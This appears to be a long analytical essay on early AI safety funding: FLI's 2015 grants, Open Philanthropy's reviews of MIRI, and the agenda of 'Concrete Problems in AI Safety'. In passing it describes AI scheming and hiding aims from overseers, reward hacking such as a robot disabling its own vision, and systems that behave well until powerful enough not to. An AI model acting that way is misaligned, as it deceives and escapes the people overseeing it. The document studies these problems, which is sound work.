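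Open Philanthropy regretted that deep learning was somewhat under-represented, and thought small budgets might be partly to blame. FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing, and some strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out, though Open Philanthropy never learned exactly why. If the budgets were the cause, they drove away some of the people whose involvement would have most helped the field's reputation.

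### What the money bought

The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* claimed 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops for the grantees. The workshop count includes events that grantees only took part in. The grants themselves paid for 15 workshops and five academic courses.

The papers varied widely in their relevance to safety. Aijun Bai and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published a way for a planning program to group very similar situations. According to FLI's note on the paper, this lets artificial agents see further ahead when choosing their next action, which sounds more like a gain in capability than in safety. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind described a way to train a system so that being interrupted doesn't affect what it learns to do. Their paper bears directly on whether people could switch off an advanced system. A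 team at MIRI worked out how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, and released the result as a working paper. A count of peer-reviewed papers would give the first two equal weight and exclude MIRI's.

Open Philanthropy said in 2015 that it did not expect to be able to tell with confidence how far the projects were succeeding, since their main benefits were long-term, but it planned to track publications and conference talks anyway. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), it used FLI's totals only as a rough guide to how many researchers had been exposed to ideas about AI safety. This use is fair, and much more modest than treating the totals as a measure of progress.

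Open Philanthropy relied on Daniel Dewey's judgement of the work's value. He had helped to run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, so he was partly assessing his own work. Dewey thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more seemed unlikely to have happened without the competition, and promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. He had little confidence in these opinions because nobody had examined the projects in depth. Open Philanthropy was less enthusiastic about six policy and strategy projects, which it would probably not have chosen. Another eight grants went to people or groups in the effective altruism community who might well have done something similar anyway.

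About eight of the 37 funded projects had been below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first annual reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a founder of the AI company Anthropic, also sat on the review panel and argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten went through, probably because of his support, and four of those eventually won grants. For these four, one expert's opinion probably mattered more than any rule about output.

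The small size of the grants surprised Open Philanthropy. Many averaged about $60,000 a year for three years, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected a single graduate student to cost. That is too little for a professor to redirect a laboratory to a new problem. It had also grown more worried that some proposals only nominally addressed safety and continued work the researchers would have done anyway. FLI had anticipated this and warned applicants that it would neither fund nor renew such projects.

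### The case for credibility

Defenders of the early grants say that in 2015 a computer scientist risked looking foolish by worrying about advanced AI, and that a competition with peer review and well-known winners made the subject respectable. They also argue that once respected researchers were working on modest safety problems, it would be easier to interest them and their colleagues in harder ones.

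FLI attracted established researchers. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) listed among the winners the president and a past president of the main American association for AI research, and the president of the field's leading international conference. One of them, Tom Dietterich, said that his grant would start work on how an AI system can act cautiously when it meets something its designers never anticipated. He was at least a senior academic describing a new direction, although people announcing a grant can be expected to speak well of it.

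In 2017 Open Philanthropy believed that the competition had prompted researchers in neighbouring fields to consider what they might do on safety, and had made such research seem more legitimate and necessary. It did not know how large the effect was. It also thought that its own contribution had probably added little, because FLI would have gone ahead without it. The more specific evidence is uneven:

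| Development | What Open Philanthropy knew | What it only suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt's workshop at a leading machine learning conference in 2016 | The grant supported it | That it helped to build the field |
| An NSF call for research proposals | Stuart Russell argued for including language like FLI's | That the competition had anything to do with NSF's approach to him |
| A programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the American military's research agency | The programme existed | That interest in the competition had contributed to it |
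| Press coverage of AI risk | No measurements | That it had become more accurate and sympathetic, perhaps partly because of the competition |

The workshop is the clearest case. Steinhardt, who also advised Open Philanthropy and co-wrote the 2016 research agenda "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", brought the subject to a conference that machine learning researchers already attended. The NSF case is less certain. An official there approached Russell partly because of an open letter on AI research priorities that FLI had published in January 2015, before it awarded any grants. Open Philanthropy couldn't say whether the competition had played a part, but it concluded that academics like Russell could influence government funding more than it had thought.

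The open letter complicates the defense. Its signatories included heads of AI research at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind. Musk said he was giving the money because leading researchers were saying AI safety was important. So some of the credibility came before the grants and helped to secure their funding. Perhaps a well-organised conference and a carefully worded letter would have achieved much of the same effect without any papers.

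It also matters which ideas spread. The NSF document was about intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves, and DARPA's programme was about systems that can explain their decisions. Both are worthwhile and suit researchers who work with present-day systems, but neither is much evidence that government agencies had become willing to pay for research on aligning a machine more capable than its overseers.

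### Academic standing a decade later

The grants do not seem to have won AI safety a lasting place in academic science. Ten years later, in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the journalist Celia Ford argued that AI safety researchers had built a separate world, with their own funders, training programmes and publishing websites, and that their ideas got too little scrutiny from outsiders. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which had changed its name from Open Philanthropy shortly before the article appeared.

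David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Ford that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. These are only two accounts, but if they are right, the respectability that FLI's grants gave the field in 2015 did not spread very far. Saphra also said that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" among students. Transformer linked the change to the growing acceptance that AI might transform society, which progress in AI could explain without the grants.

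The same article gives several reasons why safety research moved away from universities, and few of them have to do with reputation. Universities can't afford to train the largest models, and the companies that can don't give outsiders full access. Peer review is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Safety researchers are an extreme case of a general habit in machine learning of posting papers online before review. In 2023, Krueger asked people outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places, and none of the answers he listed was that academics had rejected their work. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy.

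Much of the work that supporters of the credibility defense hoped academics would do went to companies and non-profits, where a conference paper counts for less. This weakens the defense, though its supporters could hardly have foreseen the shift in 2015.

Some readers of Transformer thought the picture was unfair or several years out of date. One pointed out that most scholars at MATS, a large training programme for alignment researchers, publish at a main conference, and that the British government had made a big effort to involve traditional academics. Another was struck by how many kinds of organisation now do the research, and doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. A third described academic work as incremental because researchers propose whatever a grant committee will approve. This is the streetlight critique applied to academia, whose respect FLI had been trying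 to win.

The commenter who defended MATS added that the program's scholars who don't publish at conferences are doing work that academics don't find interesting. He meant this to excuse their lack of conference papers, but if he is right, work can be important to the field and count for little academically, as the critics say.

Researchers who leave academia still crowd into the same topics, and funders can evidently narrow a field without asking for peer-reviewed papers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed the recent enthusiasm for one kind of interpretability research to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Saphra and a co-author joked that students needed advisers, funders needed people to fund, and there was free pizza. A reader who runs a safety programme agreed that the field puts too much weight on fast progress within existing approaches.

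The dispute over "scheming" is a better test of whether credibility carried over to harder problems. An AI system schemes if it pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people in charge. Transformer reported that a group of researchers had compared work on scheming to studies of ape language fifty years ago, in which scientists read too much into what the animals did. The critics said most of the papers came from a small, close-knit set of researchers who were already worried about advanced AI and might over-interpret ambiguous behaviour. They took the risk seriously but wanted better evidence for it. The problem had become respectable enough to attract serious outside criticism, but its researchers had not earned the benefit of the doubt through earlier papers on easier problems.

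Defenders can also point to funding. In 2025 UK AISI, the British government's AI safety body, set up the Alignment Project, which has awarded its first 60 grants, with total funding of £27 million. Its partners include the country's main public research funder, a Canadian research institute, and companies such as Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The project describes the problem as keeping AI under human control as systems become more capable, and says that methods which work today may fail later. In 2015 the money for such work had to come from a billionaire and a philanthropic foundation, so public bodies have come to accept a harder version of the problem.

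It is unclear how much the FLI competition contributed to that, since AI also improved enormously over the decade. The credibility defense would be stronger if its supporters could name academics who took a small grant for a near-term problem in 2015 and later moved to research on supervising systems more capable than themselves. Open Philanthropy made its assessment too early to look for such cases.

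## Open Philanthropy's reviews of MIRI in 2016 and 2017

The Future of Life Institute had to sort about 300 proposals in a few months, whereas Open Philanthropy put far more effort into judging a single organisation, MIRI, in 2016. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, spent years mostly explaining why advanced AI might be dangerous, and made technical research its main job only in 2013. It worked outside universities, and its mathematics did not fit neatly into any academic subfield, so Open Philanthropy had trouble finding qualified reviewers. The case is a good test of the defense that funders could not judge conceptual work, because Open Philanthropy tried hard to do so and published much of what it learned.

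### How the review worked

MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months: three finished papers, a draft, and an unpublished result called "logical induction". Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an extra researcher would add. It also wanted to limit conflicts of interest, since older papers might include collaborations with Paul Christiano, one of the advisers who would review the work. Open Philanthropy passed over another paper that Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, thought more likely to impress outsiders than any it chose.

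Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each of the first four papers. The advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who had just co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a rival research agenda. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

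Open Philanthropy asked the outside reviewers whether the work was sound and new, and how long someone else would need to produce something similar. Its advisers were left to judge whether the work would reduce the risks from AI. Logical induction got no outside review because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, after a presentation in person.

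### A distant digit of pi

Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that someone could work out with enough computing time. A reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) gives the example of the 10^100th decimal digit of pi. Nobody knows it, but traditional probability theory puts the chance that it is 7 at either zero or one, because the definition of pi fixes the answer. A sensible person would say about one in ten. MIRI wanted a theory that explains why that is a good answer and extends it to harder questions.

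Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, explained that at least two rules seem reasonable for guessing an unknown digit of pi. First, the guesses should be logically consistent. The digit can't be both 3 and 7, so the chances given to the ten possible digits must not add up to more than one. Second, the guesses should reflect observed patterns. Someone who has seen a long stretch of pi in which every digit turns up about equally often should give 3 and 7 the same chance, even without a proof that the digits are evenly spread.

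The paper "Inductive Coherence" offered a method that follows the first rule, and "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" offered one that follows the second. Soares thought neither method was especially interesting by itself, but MIRI had been surprised that the simplest ways of following the two rules seemed incompatible. Its attempts to combine them led to logical induction.

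This matters for safety because a capable AI system will constantly have to guess the results of calculations it has no time to finish, including calculations about what other programs will do. Soares doubted that people could make such a system's reasoning reliable without understanding, at least in principle, what good guessing looks like. He didn't expect anyone to use these particular algorithms. One has a running time that grows double-exponentially, making it too slow for any practical use, but he counted it as progress because the earlier theoretical ideals could not be computed at all.

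### What the reviewers thought

The reviewers found most of the work nontrivial but unimpressive. Of the two outsiders who read "Asymptotic Convergence", one thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks, though a correct proof would take longer to write. The other thought a competent graduate student could do it in a day or two.

The exception was "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", a paper about getting proof-checking software to reason about its own proofs. Its outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project.

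The advisers' doubts about relevance were often specific. "Inductive Coherence" guarantees that a system's guesses will eventually become good. One adviser objected that a system could miss a pattern and still be safe, as long as it was suitably uncertain. The adviser added that a system that met the paper's standard could be certain of something it had not proved, provided that more computing time would correct the mistake. That later correction would do little to help someone relying on the system today. The objection seems strong, but the adviser considered it very possible that they had failed to understand the result.

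Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on agent foundations, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. It called the second judgement particularly tentative, and some advisers thought versions of the research could be very valuable if MIRI pursued them well. The advisers thought the reviewed work, taken together, was about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and that the student would do substantially better with supervision.

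### Why Open Philanthropy paid anyway

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, at a time when MIRI was spending about $2 million a year. It decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers.

Open Philanthropy's first reason for giving MIRI any money was that it was unsure of its own assessment. MIRI had worked on the subject for years when hardly anyone else did. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions the longest, also tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work, perhaps because he understood it better. If the research was more promising than it looked, a grant could do a lot of good, because traditional funders were unlikely to pay for the work.

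Open Philanthropy also wanted a greater variety of approaches. MIRI thought catastrophe was unusually likely and was pessimistic about the standard safety methods, so its researchers might notice ways those methods could fail that others would miss. More money would bring more people into the field without drawing them away from the leading AI laboratories, where Open Philanthropy guessed safety researchers would do more good.

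Some of Open Philanthropy's reasons were unrelated to the five results. MIRI had written about the problem of giving AI systems the right values as early as 2001, and had helped other researchers and organisations get started. It could use new money quickly, and it had just announced a second agenda, closer to machine learning, which might turn out better. Open Philanthropy also thought it owed MIRI something for the staff time the review had taken, although it said this would not justify the full amount.

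These reasons count against a simple version of the streetlight charge. A funder that paid only for visible results would have given MIRI nothing after these reviews. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI its largest grant up to that point, for research that Open Philanthropy's own advisers found unimpressive, partly because it thought it might be wrong.

The renewal terms fit the streetlight critique better. Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant after a year because it needed more time to answer its main questions. After two years, it would probably want "a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case" for the relevance of agent foundations, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit. It was therefore asking partly for legibility. Two years is fairly generous, and MIRI could have met the condition with a good explanation instead of a new theorem. But it could also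 have met it by moving people to machine learning, so the terms created the kind of pressure the critics describe.

### MIRI predicts its own bad reviews

Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked MIRI beforehand how it thought the reviews would go. Soares gave these chances for the outside reviewers, with the warning that he had not thought about them very hard:

| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good |
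|---|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% | 57% | 8% |
| "Optimal Predictors" (the draft) | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| "Proof-Producing Reflection" | 25% | 65% | 10% |

Open Philanthropy reported in its write-up that MIRI also predicted reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. MIRI thought this would probably be true whether or not it had made substantial progress.

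If MIRI was right, bad reviews were weak evidence that it had made no real progress. Suppose a funder is 30% confident that an organisation has made real progress, and reviewers will be unimpressed 80% of the time if it has and 90% of the time if it hasn't. In 100 such cases, 30 organisations have made progress and 24 of them get a poor review. Of the 70 that have made none, 63 get a poor review. Organisations with real progress therefore account for 24 of the 87 poor reviews, so a poor review should lower the funder's confidence only from 30% to about 28%.

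A good review would matter much more. Six of the 30 organisations with progress would get one, as would seven of the 70 without, so the funder's confidence that an organisation has made progress should rise from 30% to about 46%. With numbers like these, a funder should give little weight to bad reviews and much more to good ones, which are rare.

Using more reviewers helps only if their judgements are independent. If eight people separately reviewed the same work under these assumptions and none was impressed, confidence would fall to about 14%. But if all eight lack the same piece of background knowledge, they will make the same mistake, and the funder will learn little more than it would from one reviewer.

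An organisation with no worthwhile results could make the same prediction just as easily, so the prediction deserves some suspicion. Parts of it could be checked, with mixed results. Soares gave "Proof-Producing Reflection" only a 10% chance of a good outside review, but its reviewer admired it. He said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result in "Asymptotic Convergence" incorrect. One reviewer found several problems in the proofs and could not confirm that the result held, but suspected that the authors could repair it. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI posted clarifications. MIRI (2016) nonetheless described the reviews as mostly in line with its predictions.

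So the reviewers could tell MIRI's stronger technical work from its weaker work, and the 80% and 90% figures probably understate how much they knew about its quality. The figures may be more accurate for how much they knew about its relevance.

### When an easy result may be the good one

Eliezer Yudkowsky had a more basic objection to judging MIRI by its mathematics. In comments he wrote before the reviews, which Soares reproduced, he argued that progress in AI safety mostly consists of getting clearer about the problem. It is easy to joke that holding an advanced AI's off switch might be dangerous, but it takes some progress to see that nobody knows how to build a system indifferent to whether someone presses the switch. Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for such a system failed completely, but Yudkowsky still considered it a big conceptual advance because the next person would know what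 to avoid.

Yudkowsky expected the ideas that eventually mattered to have simple cores that reviewers would think they could have come up with themselves. He took complicated proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused. The review form asked how long someone else would need to derive the same results, and if Yudkowsky was right, an answer of "a day or two" might not be a criticism. Soares later said that the proof in "Asymptotic Convergence" had taken less than a week. He said the impressive part was noticing which two abilities a theory of reasoning needed and that the obvious ways of getting them conflicted.

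This is a fair point about hindsight, but it left Open Philanthropy with few ways to discover that MIRI was failing. A theorem's difficulty proved neither progress nor failure, and a baffled reviewer might lack the background. One sceptic told Soares that this made MIRI sound more like a mystical tradition than a research group. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, and it is hard to see who could have given it a fairer hearing.

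Soares blamed himself for part of the trouble. When Dewey wrote down his understanding midway through the process, Soares found that many ideas he thought he had explained had come across as something quite different. So a well-informed and sympathetic programme officer had spent much of his 100 hours misunderstanding the applicant without either of them noticing.

### Relevance or visibility

The advisers had strongly agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. This is a judgement about relevance, which a funder could also make about work with fully visible results.

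"Proof-Producing Reflection" comes close to testing whether Open Philanthropy mainly cared about visible results. The paper had appeared at an academic conference and came with working software, and its outside reviewer praised it, so it was about as legible as theoretical work gets. One adviser thought it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but was "really unexcited about this as safety research". The adviser expected powerful AI systems to rely mainly on rules of thumb and to use logic only when it was useful, so a system that reasoned by proving theorems did not seem a likely danger. A funder who mainly cared about visible results should have been much happier with this paper, so the 2016 verdict supports the rival explanation that Open Philanthropy was betting on deep learning.

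Soares mostly accepted the advisers' forecast. He agreed that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that by default people would not have a principled understanding of how it reasoned. He thought such a system would be very hard to align, and that basic research was more likely than the advisers believed to change what kind of AI came first. Deep learning has since produced all the leading AI systems, so the advisers were right about the technology, but their forecast doesn't resolve Soares's worry about what happens if people build systems they don't understand.

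### Dewey's essay

Dewey explained his own view in a summer 2017 essay about "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for the part of its agenda that the reviewers had examined. This research aimed to describe, completely and from first principles, how an ideal system would reason and make decisions. It covered logical uncertainty, decision theory, and how an agent can trust another agent that has far more computing power and whose reasoning it can't replay.

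As Dewey reconstructed MIRI's argument, advanced AI will have an enormous effect on the world, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough. Designers without a satisfying account of how the system should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic, so the designers need to understand what they are doing before they build it. Dewey and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours writing a more detailed version, but the results did not persuade them or seem to capture what MIRI believed.

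Dewey agreed with several of the premises. He thought people should be very worried about an advanced system if they had no description of its behaviour that made them confident in the system. But he doubted whether this research would supply such a description, and he gave rough numbers for his doubts.

He gave about a 25% chance that the work would apply to advanced AI systems. He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of this kind had helped anyone fix or prevent a problem in a real AI system. The nearest precedent was AIXI, a definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him it was a useful source of inspiration, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI claimed.

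His figure fell to about 20% when he accounted for how few AI researchers supported the work. It fell again, to about 10%, because he thought another approach was better and would leave little for MIRI's work to add. This approach was to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Even a rough model of human wishes would be enough for such a system to ask before doing something drastic and to avoid manipulating the people it asked, who could then correct its other mistakes.

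Critics such as Wentworth would say that this is where Dewey went wrong, since a system that learns from approval may learn to hide what its raters would dislike. Dewey himself called his arguments "pretty loose" and said that very little work had been done on whether the approach would hold for systems much more powerful than people. He also accepted that some failures would give no early warning, as when a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop behaving well. He was betting that at least some informative failures would come early, and that researchers who cared about alignment would notice them.

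### Few advocates among AI researchers

Dewey's use of academic opinion comes closest to what the streetlight critique describes. He expected good basic science to win over a reasonable number of researchers elsewhere, even if its style was unfamiliar. MIRI's distance from universities might explain some of the outside researchers' indifference, but he doubted it explained most of it. The reviewers had generally described the papers accurately, and researchers at Berkeley had taken up other problems that MIRI proposed, including how to build systems that accept correction.

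He then gave an example that counted against his argument. He was fairly sure that MIRI had made a significant advance in philosophical decision theory, yet few professional philosophers supported it. He attributed this to social factors and poor communication. He treated the rest of MIRI's agenda differently because a few philosophers who had studied the decision theory seriously had told him it was good, and he had nothing comparable for the rest. He therefore needed approval from only a small number of careful, qualified readers, which is much easier to get than popularity.

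Popularity still affected funding because Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants at the time to come from field building, and a programme that attracted few AI researchers was a poor way to build the field. Their lack of interest therefore counted against MIRI both as evidence that its research was weak and as a practical drawback. Dewey added that this did not justify funding safety research that was attractive but unpromising. A critic could reasonably reply that such research is hard to identify when attractiveness is also part of the evidence of promise.

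Other considerations favoured MIRI. Few other funders would support this research, and MIRI could expand with money alone, whereas most technical safety work also took a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time. This supports the critics' claim that neglected problems could have used the money, at least in that people were ready to spend it. Dewey wanted enough of the work to continue to show whether he had underrated it. MIRI's existing size seemed about right for that, and he was ambivalent about paying for growth.

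A comment in *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, quoted a similar argument from an August 2017 blog post. According to the post, a funder should cover the range of reasonable assumptions about AI, and MIRI worked from a combination that no other group was exploring.

### MIRI's reply

Soares thought Dewey had summarised the argument decently but wanted to change the step about minor mistakes. He meant design choices that look small early on but make the finished system very hard to align. He compared these to a decision from the early 1970s about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which was still a major source of security holes decades later. He did not think an AI system's code had to be free of bugs. He thought that if a system had a serious flaw, it would most likely not work, or its builders would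 see that it was misaligned but could not find a fix in time.

He also rejected the idea that each piece of research should prevent a particular disaster. MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system reasoning about the physical world will face it, and because a better general understanding should help with many failures. Probability theory similarly helps people design and analyse machine learning systems, though nobody invented it to prevent a specific fault in them.

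Dewey asked for examples of the failures MIRI expected its work to address and said he found parts of the reply confusing. Even a patient funder would have had trouble judging the agenda's relevance. A reviewer can usually test relevance by asking what will go wrong if nobody does the research, but for this agenda the answer was that many things might go wrong and none of them depended on one theorem.

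### The grant of 2017

A few months after the essay, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. That was $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the rate of the first grant and not far below the $1.5 million a year Open Philanthropy had refused in 2016. It now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget.

Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons. First, a machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction, which MIRI had by then released as a paper. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, but said they were interested in AI safety and that at least one of its close advisers and the machine learning community in general considered them outstanding. It had previously found nobody of that standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Second, it had made several more grants in the area since 2016, so a large one to MIRI would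 no longer look like an outsized endorsement.

MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) pointed out that the funder's opinion of MIRI's technical output had improved after the logical induction paper.

The bet on deep learning explains the 2016 verdict well but not the 2017 increase, because neither reason for the increase concerned how soon powerful AI might arrive or what methods would produce it. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research, given the balance of its advisers' opinions. However, a finished paper and a favourable review from a reader it trusted had made it much more confident that MIRI's work had a real chance of proving extremely valuable. Legibility therefore helped the conceptual researchers in this case. It was not sufficient, since Open Philanthropy said that it would not generally make such a grant on the strength of one review, without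 MIRI's history and distinctive outlook.

The change surprised the sceptic who had compared MIRI to a mystical tradition. He had bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable. He lost, and the winner had him give the money to MIRI.

Logical induction was one of the five results in the 2016 review, but none of the outside reviewers saw it. They read the two papers that led to it and thought that line of research was unlikely to be productive. If MIRI had written up the result six months earlier, it might have got the larger grant the first time.

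### How much the difficulty of judging excuses

This case supports the defense that funders could not assess conceptual work, because Open Philanthropy made a serious effort and still struggled. It consulted a dozen reviewers, and Dewey alone spent the equivalent of several working weeks on the agenda. He could summarise MIRI's basic argument to Soares's satisfaction, but his attempts at a more detailed version failed, and at least one adviser thought they might have misread a paper.

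The reviewers ranked the papers by technical quality, found gaps in a proof and raised objections to the papers' relevance that MIRI itself mostly called reasonable. But they could not settle how hard it would be to align systems that nobody understood in principle. More skill in mathematical logic would not have helped, and the same uncertainty applied to the alternatives, since nobody in 2016 could show that training on human approval would work for systems more capable than their overseers. One adviser judged "Proof-Producing Reflection" about as promising as other safety research they had seen proposed, including proposals to the Future of Life Institute, and considered most of the field speculative.

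If a funder cannot judge the value of either conceptual or empirical work, that inability gives it no reason to prefer empirical work. It does help explain a tilt toward machine learning, because a funder can more easily overlook its own ignorance when a project has produced a working system and a table of results. To justify the tilt, Open Philanthropy needed its other arguments, that powerful AI would probably come from deep learning and that popular research would build the field faster. It made both openly, and others can dispute them.

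The tilt also cost MIRI less than the critique might suggest. The smaller grant in 2016 left it $1 million short of what it might have received that year, and the 2017 grant closed most of the annual gap. In February 2019 Open Philanthropy (2019) added $2,652,500 over two years, although its view of the basic pros and cons had changed little. The critique is stronger when applied to less established researchers. MIRI got its hearing because it had been writing about AI risk since 2001, knew several of the people judging it and could spare senior staff for months of discussion. A newcomer with an equally obscure idea could hardly have expected 100 hours of a programme officer's time, and would have needed something a busy reader could understand much faster.

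## "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and what became of its five problems

The four advisers who found most of MIRI's results unimpressive had just published their own research agenda with John Schulman of OpenAI and Dan Mané of Google Brain. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five problems that the group thought researchers could start experimenting on at once. They chose the problems partly for that reason, which makes the agenda a natural target for the streetlight critique. Ten years have passed, which is long enough to see how easy the problems turned out to be.

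### The five problems

The paper counts as an accident any harmful and unexpected result from a system that its designer meant for something else, and sorts accidents by where the designer went wrong. The objective itself may be wrong, which covers side effects and reward hacking. The designer may know the right objective but be unable to afford to check it often, which is the problem of scalable oversight. Or the objective may be fine and the trouble comes from how the system learns, as in safe exploration and distributional shift. A robot that cleans an office illustrates all five:

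| Problem | What goes wrong | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | The objective ignores everything except the task | Knocks over a vase because that route is quicker |
| Reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | Disables its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the true objective costs too much | Bins a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers, because it can seldom ask |
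| Safe exploration | Trying things out does lasting damage | Puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | Uses its office habits on a factory floor |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sought problems "ready for experimentation today". Public discussion of accidents had concentrated on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, which the paper argued led to imprecise speculation. Olah (2016) made the same case in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the Google research blog post announcing the paper, where he said that concerns should rest on real machine learning research.

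"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" faced a sceptical audience. Introducing an interview about the paper in *Transcript*, Conn (2016) described watching all four of that summer's White House symposia on AI research, where researchers kept insisting that talks should deal only with short-term issues.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" chose problems that were ready for experiments, which sounds like the streetlight effect, but it also looked for problems that would get worse as AI improved. It predicted more use of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, more complicated environments, and more systems that act without a person approving each step. It noted that an agent might have to be quite sophisticated before it could hack its reward dangerously, and suggested that this was why so few people had studied the problem. It reviewed a sizeable literature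 on safe exploration and distributional shift, but found much less on the other three problems and described its own suggestions for them as preliminary.

### Why the vase is harder than it looks

A designer can stop the robot from breaking a vase by penalising broken vases. The robot may still short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list everything it shouldn't do. The general problem is to write down "do the task without disturbing anything else" in a form that a machine can use.

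One obvious method is to penalise the robot according to how much the room differs from its starting state. If a colleague then puts a cup of coffee on a desk, the robot can reduce its penalty by taking the coffee away. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that such an agent would resist all change, including changes that people make.

A better method compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. The coffee appears in both versions, so the robot isn't penalized for it, but it is penalized for the broken vase, which appears in only one. This stops working when the robot is carrying something heavy, because suddenly doing nothing may then be the most destructive choice available. The result also depends on how the designer measures the distance between the two versions. A spinning fan can count as a constant feature of the room or as something that changes every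 instant.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers penalising influence, so that a robot would avoid bringing a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. An existing measure of influence, called empowerment, is the greatest amount of information an agent's actions can convey about what happens next. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not. Somebody writing down everything the agent does would raise its empowerment a great deal, with almost no effect on the world. An agent penalised for empowerment might even smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

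Most of this is conceptual work that proposes definitions and explains why each one fails. It resembles the progress Yudkowsky claimed for MIRI, where a failed proposal shows the next person what to avoid. But the paper then describes an experiment anybody could run, in which an agent has to move a block across a simulated room where the vases are in new places every time.

Some critics think the damage came from translating safety into the language of machine learning at all. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo (2026), who has worked on safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, says Open Philanthropy and others, including himself, pushed hard for alignment researchers to use the field's existing concepts. He calls this a significant mistake. He recalls that even the idea of instructing an AI system in ordinary language confused machine learning researchers, who assumed that a designer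 had to specify goals through a reward; people now instruct chatbots this way every day. He thinks new ideas about alignment needed shelter until they were better developed, and that adapting them for sceptics wasted time and sometimes muddled them.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is open to this criticism of making ideas legible too early, because it describes nearly everything in terms of objectives and rewards. But Ngo also grants that machine learning researchers are good at forcing others to be precise. The discussion of the vase supports him on that point, since the demand for a formula exposed the weaknesses in each idea.

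### The university grants

Open Philanthropy soon funded university research on much the same questions. In 2016 it gave about $5.6 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley under Stuart Russell. Russell's group had proposed that a machine should learn a person's goals by working with that person, which Amodei and colleagues had listed as a possible answer to side effects. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave about $1.3 million over four years to Percy Liang's group at Stanford, whose planned topics included resistance to deliberate attacks and systems that can detect when they lack knowledge. It also gave about $1.45 million over four years to Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan at Berkeley, who planned to study how robots misbehave when their objectives are slightly wrong.

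Open Philanthropy's stated reasons were mostly about field building. It wanted to create a path for young researchers and establish AI safety as an academic subject, as well as make technical progress. These grants are also poor examples of a funder demanding quick results, because four years is long enough for a doctoral student to fail at something and recover. The pressure to publish came from the universities, and students on these grants would have felt it regardless of what Open Philanthropy thought of papers.

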